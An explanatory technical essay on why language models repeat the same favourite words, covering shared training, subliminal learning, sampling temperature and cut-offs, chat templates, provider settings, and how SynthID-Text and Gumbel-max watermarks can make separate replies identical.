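Every row has more successes than expected by chance, so a shared start is not strictly necessary. But the typical increase between different models is tiny, even though the last column leaves out the failed runs.

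The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, and at one setting the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the share fell to 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. They found no effect when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues did find one in Pythia.

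Training on next-token probabilities works much better across models. Tang and colleagues had student models write ordinary text without animal words, then trained them to match the teacher model's probabilities at each token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is less mysterious than the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities include those for "bear" even where the word doesn't appear. When the researchers left animal names out of the training signal, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

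Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for agreement between companies whose models have different bases, though it could add to the resemblance within a family. Ordinary text is a more plausible route. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose, even after filtering. No hidden signal is needed to explain "serendipity", since the word itself is in OLMo's data.

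### Copying or similar human text?

Models from different companies could also end up with the same favourites because they were trained separately on similar human writing. This is enough to explain why models agree on "oak", since base models already tend to rank the popular answers first and oak is an obvious example of a tree for people too. Copying could still have made the agreement stronger.

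For "Elara", copying is the better explanation, because human fiction hardly contains the name. But copying does not give every model the same favourite. OLMo's fine-tuning data includes stories with all three names, yet the four models in the study have three different favourites among them, and Claude rarely uses any of the names. Which habits survive seems to depend on each company's training.

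It is harder to tell whether models copied "serendipity" from one another. People use the word too, so models could have learned to favour it independently. Its late appearance in OLMo and its frequency in the invented tool's output suggest copying. But the finished OLMo 3.1 32B rarely gives the word, and the companies whose models give it most often do not publish their training data. Copying also cannot explain why the first model preferred the word. Both explanations could be partly right. Human text may have given an early chatbot a mild preference, which preference tuning strengthened before other companies trained on its answers.

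## Why does random sampling not restore variety?

A model draws each token at random, but when one word has nearly all the probability, other words rarely appear. Raising the temperature makes them more likely, but only slightly unless the temperature is so high that nonsense becomes more likely too.

### What temperature does to a strong favourite

The temperature formula can also be written in terms of probabilities instead of logits, as in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025):

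p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

When a model chooses between only two words, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose a model gives "serendipity" a probability of 0.97 and "lantern" 0.03, odds of about 32 to 1. At temperature 2, the odds fall to the square root of that, about 5.7 to 1, and the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.15. The chance that two conversations give the same word falls only from 94% to 75%. A 60/40 split would take a temperature of about 8.6, and no finite temperature gives an even split.

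Some models favour one answer even more strongly. The tuned gemma-3-4b that Ansari tested gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. If each number were a single token and the other 29 numbers shared the remaining probability equally, 17 would still have a probability of about 0.9 at temperature 2.

The other words gain more probability in total when there are many of them, but so do nonsensical tokens, and a model's vocabulary contains far more unsuitable tokens than suitable ones. In an invented example, the favourite has 97% of the probability, 30 other good words share 2.9%, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.1%.

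| Temperature | Favourite | 30 other good words | 100,000 nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

At temperature 2 most answers are nonsense, yet the favourite is still about 32 times as likely as any one of the other good words. Real distributions don't have such a flat tail, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but the same thing happens in practice. Temperature changes a token's probability according to its current size, and a good rare word may be no more probable than a meaningless fragment. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* concludes that a higher temperature can recover valid answers by chance but cannot select them.

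Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, measured this on tasks where they could list every valid answer, such as generating a string of random digits. They calculated the exact probability of each valid string under OLMo 3 7B at different temperatures. Raising the temperature spread probability over the rarer strings, but the share of invalid output grew faster. This trade-off was worse for longer strings, since each extra digit is another chance for an error.

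### Cutting off the tail

Most systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing, to keep nonsense out. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

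These rules can delete the rare words altogether. With "serendipity" at 0.97, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only that word, so the model gives the same answer every time, even though the draw is nominally random. A min-p of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.097 and also removes "lantern". The popular program llama.cpp, which Renda and colleagues used in 2023, had a default temperature of 0.8, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 40. With those settings, "lantern" would never appear.

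The result also depends on whether the software applies the temperature before or after the cut-off. In the invented example, a top-p of 0.95 applied at temperature 1 leaves only the favourite, and raising the temperature afterwards cannot bring the other words back. If the software first raises the temperature to 1.5, the same cut-off keeps all 31 good words, along with about 81,000 nonsense tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that this damages long outputs. Two small Qwen models scored 1% on a set of long procedural tasks at temperature 1.5 with a top-p of 0.95. They scored 25% when the software chose the tokens to keep at temperature 1 and only then applied the higher temperature.

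A cut-off in the right place would solve the problem for some requests. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked a tuned Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state, the model ranked the valid tokens above the others. A rule given the number of valid tokens could therefore keep only those and flatten their probabilities. This produced only real states, in nearly equal proportions. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because none of them could place the cut-off where the valid tokens ended.

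In open-ended writing, there may be no clear boundary between sensible and senseless continuations. The same researchers took one point in a story, tried tokens far down the model's ranking, completed the text after each, and had another model judge the result. Sensible and senseless continuations were mixed throughout the tail, so any cut-off wouldexclude some sensible ones or admit some senseless ones. "Pick a word" also has no fixed list of answers, and is probably more like the story than the states.

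Cut-offs add to the repetition but are not its main cause. Ansari asked each model for an integer from 1 to 30 and calculated the share of probability that would have to move to make the choice uniform, with and without a top-p of 0.95. At temperature 1, the cut-off raised this share by a median of 0.035 and by at most 0.082. Most of the tuned models already concentrated their probability on so few numbers that the cut-off had little to remove. The largest effect came at temperature 0.7, where the cut-off reduced the numbers that Qwen3-0.6B could give from 30 to 5 and raised the favourite's probability from 0.58 to 0.80. On a second machine with a different number format, 11 numbers remained, because tiny rounding differences changed which ones fell within the limit.

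### Why one-word answers are the extreme case

Fine-tuning reduces variety most at the start of a reply. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this with the branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average entropy per token (in nats). It can be read as the effective number of equally likely next tokens. They sampled replies from base and tuned Llama models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Tuning divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and at the first token positions it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to about 0.26 bits, the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045.

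In a long reply, small differences can accumulate, and an unlikely early token can lead to a different text. A one-word answer ends before that can happen, so its variety has to come from the first token or two, where tuned models differ most from base models.

The figure of 1.2 doesn't apply directly to a one-word answer. The first tokens of an ordinary reply are often a stock opening such as "Sure", and Yang and colleagues think that tuning works largely by steering the model towards such openings, which a one-word answer doesn't have. Ansari's probabilities are more relevant here because they cover the whole answer. Depending on the model, they range from nearly all on one answer to fairly spread out.

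Yang and colleagues also tested how much sampling settings affect accuracy on science and mathematics exam questions. Switching from the default settings to temperature 1 with no cut-off lowered the base Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 78% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The difference between the base and tuned models was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where the tuned model lost about a fifth of its accuracy and the base model nearly a third.

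### The effect of the chat format

Chat software wraps each request in a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Format* that the template itself makes replies less varied. They gave five tuned models nine kinds of task, both in the full template and as a bare instruction, at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9. The bare instruction produced more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, removing the template doubled the average distance between completions of the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38.

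Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" gave more variety than the full template but less than no labels. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it.

Some of the extra variety could come from worse answers. Without the template, a tuned model may fall back on continuing text like a base model, and a reward model scored the templated replies higher. But Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data without chat markers. Its replies were more varied than the ordinary version's on eight of the nine tasks, and the reward model scored them higher. Fine-tuning may therefore teach a model to associate its narrow behaviour with the markers, although this result comes from only one small model.

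Chatbot users cannot remove the template. The template can help explain why each model repeats itself, but it doesn't determine which word the model repeats.

### How providers run the models

Many providers don't let users change the sampling. When Parikh repeated the census with a requested temperature of 0, 58 of the 105 connections gave less varied answers and 47 did not. The 47 included the connections for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. He counted the setting as applied if the number of different answers per run fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. This test can miss a connection that applies the setting if the model's answers hardly varied to begin with, so fewer than 47 may actually ignore it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave only about 1.2 different words in eight runs.

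Documentation confirms part of the result. OpenRouter, the service Parikh used, states that Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) explains that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support temperature either. OpenAI returns an error if a direct request includes that setting, but an intermediary may drop the setting and forward the request without telling the user. The same study lists Claude without reasoning among the models that do apply temperature, which conflicts with Parikh's result for at least some versions.

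Where the temperature setting worked, greedy decoding removed most of the variety of lightly tuned models. WizardLM-2, an open model, had an average surprisal of 3.04 bits in the main census and 0.94 at temperature 0, the lowest of all. Its most likely answers are conventional, and it looked original only because it often sampled less likely ones. Average surprisal fell by 1.85 bits for Hermes 4 70B and by 1.98 for Phi-4. Phi-4 was still the least conventional model at 3.32 bits, so even its most likely answers are unusual. Sampling can therefore produce variety when training has left a broad distribution, and a provider can make such a model give the same answers as the others by lowering the temperature, without retraining it.

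Because some connections ignore the setting, Parikh also scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category. WizardLM-2 again fell sharply, to 1.95 bits, but Claude Fable 5 stayed at 1.81, compared with 1.76 in the main census. Claude Fable 5 therefore differs from other models because of its favourite answers, and sampling contributes little to the difference.

Other details of how a model is served can matter as much as temperature. The finished version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model from Nvidia, scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it on his own machine with its weights rounded to 8 bits, but 1.90 bits through OpenRouter. The two runs had the same most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories. Parikh doesn't identify the cause, and treats scores from local and hosted runs as not comparable.

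Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different replies. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can slightly change the results of the arithmetic. When the company used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 replies were the same. These slight differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied, so they would rarely replace a word with a probability of 0.97.

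### What reasoning does to a random choice

In the census, models gave more conventional answers with step-by-step reasoning on than with it off. Reasoning could have added variety, because the model samples hundreds of tokens before it answers, and different reasoning texts could lead to different words.

Mihalik's *Picking a Random Number* includes part of the reasoning that Moonshot AI's model kimi-k2.5 produced when asked for a number between 1 and 6. The model first picks 4, then switches to 3, 2, 5, 1, 6 and 3 again, and finally answers 4. Nothing in the reasoning favored any of the numbers, so the final choice depended on the model's next-token distribution, just as it would have at the start. One trace is weak evidence, since a fair die also gives 4 a sixth of the time. But 4 was the most common answer for every model in Mihalik's benchmark, and each major laboratory had at least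 one model that always answered 4.

A model can also describe a random procedure in its reasoning without carrying it out. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, one output describes flipping a coin seven times and reading the result as a binary number, and arrives at 74. Its claim that the flips match the numbers from 1 to 100 one to one is false, because seven flips have 128 possible results. Other reasoning texts in the study suggest using a phone number, or picking a higher number when feeling energetic. The number reached in the reasoning often differed from the one in the final answer.

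Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off for several Gemini and Qwen models and still found heavily skewed choices. Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time. This is compatible with the census, because a model that always gives the same odd word has high surprisal but no variety.

It is unclear why reasoning makes answers more conventional. Reasoning that lists several candidates may usually include the standard one, which the model then picks. Yang and colleagues found that Llama models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning had a lower branching factor than ordinary tuned Llamas at every length they compared, but only on exam questions, which have one right answer.

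### Seeds, caches and disguised models

Identical answers can also have causes that have nothing to do with a model's preferences. The random numbers used in sampling come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a provider fixed the seed, one model would repeat its answer to the same text even if it had no favourite. (Watermarking replaces the ordinary random numbers with ones that depend on a secret key, a separate case.)

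A shared seed could even make two models agree. If both gave "serendipity", "ephemeral" and "lantern" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their software arranged the words in the same order, they would match every time, compared with 38% of the time for independent draws. Models from different companies are unlikely to match this way because the companies run separate systems and usually number their tokens differently.

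A response cache stores the reply to a request and returns it when the same request comes again, instead of sampling a new one. It could make different models give the same reply only if it ignored which model the user had asked for. Many providers use a different kind, a prompt cache, which stores the network's calculations for the prompt, but the model still samples a new reply.

Neither a fixed seed nor a response cache can explain the census as a whole. If a model gave the same word in all eight runs of each category, its ratio of different answers to runs would be 12.5%. The lowest ratio in Parikh's table is 14%, so every model varied at least occasionally. A cache that affected only some hosts or prompts would be harder to detect.

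Sending the same system prompt to several models can push their answers in the same direction, especially if the prompt contains an example word. Parikh sent no system prompt, so the 46% for "serendipity" does not depend on one unless the hosting companies added their own.

Finally, two names may refer to the same model, as Bruckner suspected of Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count long rows of identical items. Each model they could measure lost count at a fairly stable length, and this length, together with the wrong answers around it, identified the model being served under a given name.

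Duplicates inflate agreement only slightly. One extra name for a model that always answers "serendipity" adds less than one percentage point to the word's share among 105 models. Resold models would have to make up a large part of the census to account for 46%, and the differences Bruckner measured between models make that unlikely.

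## How does tournament sampling choose a word?

A provider can replace the ordinary random numbers in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key, then use the key to test whether its model wrote a text. This kind of watermark affects the random draw, which is the only thing that makes a model's answer to "Pick a word" vary.

A provider could also recognise its model's text by storing every reply and searching the archive, which raises privacy concerns, or by training a classifier to spot machine-written text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that such classifiers perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag more text by non-native speakers. The paper's method, SynthID-Text, leaves the model's training alone and changes only how the software selects each token. The detector needs the text and the key, but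 not the model.

The watermark relies on word choices that hardly matter to the reader. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". The key determines many such choices in a way that looks random to anyone who doesn't have it.

### One token, step by step

SynthID-Text starts from the next-token distribution after the software has applied the temperature and any cut-off, such as top-p. It therefore cannot bring back a token that the cut-off removed, and it has no effect when only one token is left. The software then selects a token in four steps:

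1. It feeds the watermark key and the last few tokens of the text into a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. This number is the seed. Dathathri and colleagues used the last four tokens in their experiments.
2. It hashes the seed with each token and each round number to give every token in the vocabulary a g-value for every round. The g-value is usually 0 or 1, with equal chances.
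3. It draws 2^m candidates from the next-token distribution, where m is the number of rounds. The same token can appear many times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value wins, and a random choice breaks ties. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new g-values, until one token remains.

Suppose a model gives "serendipity" a probability of 0.5, "ephemeral" 0.3 and "lantern" 0.2, and each word is a single token. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates. In this invented example, the key and the preceding tokens produce these g-values:

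| Round | serendipity | ephemeral | lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The software draws four copies of "serendipity" and two each of "ephemeral" and "lantern". In the first round, "ephemeral" beats "serendipity", "lantern" beats "serendipity", and two copies of "serendipity" meet, so one of them goes through. "Ephemeral" and "lantern" tie in the last match, and a random choice picks "ephemeral". In the second round, "serendipity" beats one "ephemeral" and "lantern" beats the other. "Lantern" then beats "serendipity" in the final and becomes the next token, although it was the least likely word at the start.

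### The same tournament as a formula

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Played out literally, such a tournament would need more than a billion candidates for every token. The software can avoid this by calculating how each round changes the probabilities and then drawing a single token from the final distribution. With g-values of 0 or 1 and two candidates per match, the update is

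p′(w) = p(w) · (1 + g(w) − r), where r = Σ p(v) · g(v)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w before the round, p′(w) is its probability afterwards, and r is the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1.

The formula follows from the rules of a single match. If w has a g-value of 1, it can win in three ways:

- Both candidates are w, with probability p(w)².
- One candidate is w and the other has a g-value of 0, with probability 2p(w)(1 − r). In this case w always wins.
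- One candidate is w and the other is a different token with a g-value of 1, with probability 2p(w)(r − p(w)). In this case w wins half the time.

These add up to p(w)(2 − r), which matches the formula for g(w) = 1. If w has a g-value of 0, it can win only against itself or, half the time, against another token with a g-value of 0. Its chance of winning is p(w)² + p(w)(1 − r − p(w)) = p(w)(1 − r), which also matches the formula.

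In the first round of the example, "ephemeral" and "lantern" have a g-value of 1, so r = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The new probabilities are:

- serendipity: 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.25
- ephemeral: 0.3 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.45
- lantern: 0.2 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.30

Each first-round winner is an independent draw from this new distribution, so the same formula applies to the second round. Now "serendipity" and "lantern" have a g-value of 1, and r = 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55:

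- serendipity: 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 0.55) = 0.3625
- ephemeral: 0.45 × (1 + 0 − 0.55) = 0.2025
- lantern: 0.30 × (1 + 1 − 0.55) = 0.435

### Why the average over keys stays the same

With this key, two rounds more than double the probability of "lantern". Other keys would favour other words, and the changes cancel out across all possible keys. Dathathri and colleagues call a method with this property non-distortionary.

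*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the average of p′(w) over keys is p(w). Each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average over keys is ½. Since r is a weighted average of g-values, its average is also ½. p′(w) is p(w) multiplied by 1 + g(w) − r, and the average of that factor is 1 + ½ − ½ = 1.

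Three words can receive g-values in only eight ways, all equally likely, so it is easy to check the result for the first round:

| g-values (serendipity, ephemeral, lantern) | serendipity | ephemeral | lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
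| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Each later round uses new, independent g-values. On average, a round leaves the distribution it starts with unchanged, so the average after any number of rounds is still the original distribution.

The result depends on having exactly two candidates per match. If each match had three candidates and the model could choose between only two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one round would lower the first word's probability to 0.882 on average. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality.

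The proof also assumes new g-values for every token. If the same four tokens occur twice in a reply, they produce the same seed and the same g-values, so the watermark favours the same words again. This can trap a model in a loop. SynthID-Text prevents this with repeated context masking, which keeps a list of the contexts already used and samples the next token without the watermark when one recurs. In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues cleared the list after each reply, but a provider can keep it for longer.

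Such repeats are not rare in long texts. In *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had to exclude 231 positions (about 4%) from a partly machine-written document of 5,454 tokens because the four preceding tokens had already occurred in the same order.

### What many rounds do under one key

Providers do not choose a new key for every reply. The g-values are fixed for a given key and sequence of preceding tokens, and each round tends to narrow the distribution further. The table continues the example through rounds four and five, again with invented g-values.

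| After round | g-values (serendipity, ephemeral, lantern) | serendipity | ephemeral | lantern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.5000 | 0.3000 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.2500 | 0.4500 | 0.3000 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.3625 | 0.2025 | 0.4350 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.2048 | 0.1144 | 0.6808 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.2282 | 0.0131 | 0.7587 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.0521 | 0.0161 | 0.9318 |

After five rounds, this key selects "lantern" 93% of the time. Averaged over keys, every round raises the collision probability (the chance that two draws give the same word), unless one token already has all the probability. In the example, the first round raises it from 38% to 43% on average, although with this particular key it makes the distribution more even.

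*Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that with enough rounds, the distribution converges on a single token. On average, a round leaves each token's probability unchanged, so the probabilities form a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. The distribution can converge only to one that no further round would change. If two tokens still had some probability, a round that gave them different g-values would change it, so only one token can remain.

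The key determines which token remains. Because each token's average probability across keys stays the same, the remaining token would be "serendipity" for 50% of keys, "ephemeral" for 30% and "lantern" for 20%. A method can therefore be non-distortionary over all keys and still give the same word nearly every time under one of them. He, Li and colleagues simulated a distribution over ten tokens and found nearly all the probability on one token after 30 rounds.

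In ordinary writing the preceding tokens keep changing, so the favoured words change too. People publicly disagree about whether the watermark noticeably reduces the variety of a model's answers.

### How the detector scores a text

To check a text, the detector recomputes the g-values from the key and the text. The simplest score is the average g-value of the text's tokens over all positions and rounds. Text written without the key should score about 0.5, because its author could not have known which tokens had high g-values. Watermarked text should score higher.

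How much higher depends on how much choice the model had. If the two candidates in a match are the same token, the winner's g-value averages 0.5. If they are different, the winner has the higher of two random g-values, which averages 0.75. With a collision probability of C, the winner of a first-round match therefore has an average g-value of

0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − C)

For the three words above, C is 0.38 and the average is 0.655. For a model that gives "serendipity" a probability of 0.97 and "lantern" 0.03, C is 0.94 and the average is about 0.515. Later rounds usually add less because earlier rounds have already narrowed the distribution.

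Small differences become clear in a long text. A passage of 200 tokens with 30 rounds per token has 6,000 g-values. Without a watermark, about 3,000 of them should be 1, with a standard deviation of about 39. A count of 3,120 is 3.1 standard deviations above the expected count, and about one in 1,000 unwatermarked texts would have a count at least that high.

A one-word answer usually has too few g-values for such a test, especially if the model strongly favours that word. Dathathri and colleagues mention mode collapse from RLHF as one reason a watermark may be weak. If training has made a model answer "serendipity" almost every time, the tournament can rarely select anything else.

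### The Gumbel-max method

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an earlier method in 2022. It also computes pseudorandom numbers from a key and the preceding tokens, but it has no tournament. Each token w receives a number U(w) between 0 and 1, and the software selects the token with the highest value of

log U(w) / p(w)

If "serendipity", "ephemeral" and "lantern" receive 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, their values are −1.83, −1.19 and −2.55, so the software selects "ephemeral".

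This method is also non-distortionary. With the sign reversed, each word's value behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate p(w). The software selects the word whose event happens first, and when the rates add up to 1, the chance of each event happening first equals its rate. Over all keys, "serendipity" is therefore chosen half the time.

Under a single key, however, the same preceding tokens and probabilities always give the same token. Tournament sampling with a limited number of rounds, by contrast, still makes a random draw at the end, as He, Shang and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*. After the five rounds above, that draw would give a word other than "lantern" about 7% of the time. With more rounds, the two methods become more alike.

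He, Li and colleagues measure the strength of a watermark by how much information the key gives about the chosen token. For a non-distortionary method, this cannot exceed the entropy of the original distribution. Gumbel-max reaches that limit, and tournament sampling approaches it as the number of rounds grows. The limit is 1.49 bits for the three words above and 0.19 bits for the model that gives "serendipity" a probability of 0.97. In practice, Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Gumbel-max in texts of the same length, particularly when the model's distribution had low entropy.

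### Where these watermarks run

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced text watermarking for Gemini in May 2024. Dathathri and colleagues had tested the non-distortionary version on live traffic, comparing user ratings of about 20 million replies with and without the watermark. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02, both well within the margin of error. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, raters who saw both versions side by side found no significant difference in quality. But both tests judged replies to one request at a time, so they cannot show whether a model repeats itself across conversations.

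Tournament sampling adds little time to text generation. On an open model with 7 billion parameters, 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

OpenAI implemented Gumbel-max internally, according to He, Shang and colleagues. The open-source program vLLM, which runs language models, also offers it as an option.

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August, the Act has required AI providers that serve the EU market to mark machine-generated content. In July, Anthropic had signed a code of practice on how to do this, which has about 190 signatories, including several other major developers. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit the watermark to one region.

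According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models it launches on or after 2 August carry the watermark from the start, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The law allows older models a transition period until the end of the year, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026). Users cannot turn the watermark off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*. However, Anthropic warns that six older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably produce it when a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

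Anthropic introduced the watermark while Parikh was still collecting the census answers, so some of Claude's answers may carry it and others not.

Anthropic has published the general method but few details. It says that the key and "a few words that come before" determine the choice, but not how many tokens that means. It has not given the number of rounds, the number of candidates per match or the distribution of the g-values. It has also not said whether it changes its key over time, or whether it masks repeated contexts and for how long. It reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. Until it publishes the further technical guidance it has promised, outsiders can calculate what tournament sampling would do under assumed settings, but not how strongly it affects Claude's choice of a word.

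## Can a watermark make models repeat an answer?

A watermark can make one model repeat itself even though each reply on its own is as random as before. Take the model that gives "serendipity", "ephemeral" and "lantern" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose its provider uses Gumbel-max with one secret key, and every conversation starts with the same pseudorandom numbers. A user who doesn't know the key still has a 50% chance of seeing "serendipity" in the first conversation. The second conversation then gives the same word, so the chance of seeing "serendipity" twice is also 50%, compared with 25% for independent draws.

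### One reply or several

Dathathri and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A watermark is single-sequence non-distortionary if the probability of each possible reply, averaged over keys, is the same as without the watermark. It is K-sequence non-distortionary if the probability of getting any given K replies to K separate requests, averaged over keys, equals the product of their separate probabilities without the watermark. The example above meets the first condition but fails the second for K = 2, because two "serendipity" replies have a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.5 × 0.5.

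SynthID-Text can meet either condition, depending on how long it keeps its list of used contexts. If the software clears the list after every reply, the watermark biases the same choices in the same way in the next conversation. If the list covers the last K replies, the software samples without the watermark wherever a context has already occurred in one of them.

A longer list preserves variety but leaves fewer tokens watermarked. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SynthID-Text researchers configured the method for a single reply for that reason. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* also gives K = 1 as the default in the published implementation.

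The SynthID-Text paper acknowledges in its supplement that single-sequence non-distortion "does not necessarily preserve diversity across multiple responses", and watermarked replies to the same prompt resemble one another more than unwatermarked ones do. The supplement adds that this could be a problem for systems that generate many replies and select the best. Keyvan (2026) quotes it at length in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*.

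### Where the first token gets its seed

The watermark can repeat a choice only if the same context comes up again. For "Pick a word" this happens at the first token, before the reply contains any text. A sampler that builds its contexts only from reply tokens fills the empty places with a placeholder called padding. Guo and colleagues point out that in such samplers, including the one in vLLM, the first context of every reply is therefore all padding, whatever the user asked.

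The second token's context also repeats across conversations. If "serendipity" begins with a token such as "ser", the next context is padding followed by "ser" in every reply that starts with that token. A one-word answer may end before the reply has produced a context of its own.

A sampler could instead use the last tokens of the prompt. In a chat, this would probably change little, because the chat template puts the same markers before every reply, and these markers can fill most or all of a four-token context. The marker that separates a model's reasoning from its final answer could have the same effect. Anthropic has not published how Claude's sampler handles the first token.

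### How much each round adds

The formula for a tournament round also shows how quickly repetition can grow. The following calculation is original, not a published result. Each round multiplies a word's probability by 1 + g − r, where g is the word's g-value and r is the total probability of the words with a g-value of 1. If the model spreads its probability over very many words, r is close to ½ under almost any key, so the factor is about 3/2 for half of the words and about 1/2 for the other half. The collision probability C is the sum of the squared probabilities, so each word's contribution is multiplied by about 9/4 or 1/4. These factors average 5/4, so each round multiplies C by about 1.25.

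With no approximation, the average collision probability after one round is

C + ¼ · (C + C² − 2 Σ p³)

The growth factor is never more than 1.25 − C/4, so it shrinks as the distribution narrows.

| Starting distribution | Chance of a match before | Average after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely words | 0.100% | 0.125% |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 38.0% | 43.1% |
| 0.97 and 0.03 | 94.18% | 94.26% |

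Ten rounds would raise the first figure to about 0.9%. Thirty rounds could multiply a very small collision probability by at most 1.25³⁰, or about 800, and by less once a few words start to dominate. A watermark therefore adds the most repetition to a model whose answers were already varied, and very little to one that gives "serendipity" 97% of the time.

### Ten identical answers

Guo and colleagues measured the effect on systems that ask a model the same question several times. Such systems may take the most common answer, or treat disagreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Both assume the replies are independent.

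The researchers ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in vLLM at temperature 1 and requested ten replies to each of 600 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They applied vLLM's built-in watermark, which uses Gumbel-max sampling rather than a tournament, with contexts of four reply tokens. In a second mode, vLLM samples the first four tokens normally and also skips any context that occurs in the prompt. The table shows how often all ten replies were identical.

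| Sampling | Short answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Reasoning and answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Default watermark | 99.9% | 88% | 99% |
| Second mode | 36% | 20% | 91% |

With the default watermark, the model gave ten identical short answers to almost every question. Normally, an answer is more likely to be right when more of the ten replies agree on it. Under the watermark, the level of agreement predicted correctness no better than chance. Mistral's Ministral-3-8B behaved much the same, giving ten identical short answers to 99.6% of questions with the watermark and 5% without it.

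Short answers repeat because padding gives all ten replies the same starting context. The probabilities are also the same, so the replies select the same first token, which gives them the same context for the second. They continue to match until a context repeats within the reply and the software switches to ordinary sampling, but most short answers end before that happens. The second mode uses ordinary sampling for the first four tokens, so the replies can differ from the start, and the figure returns to 36%.

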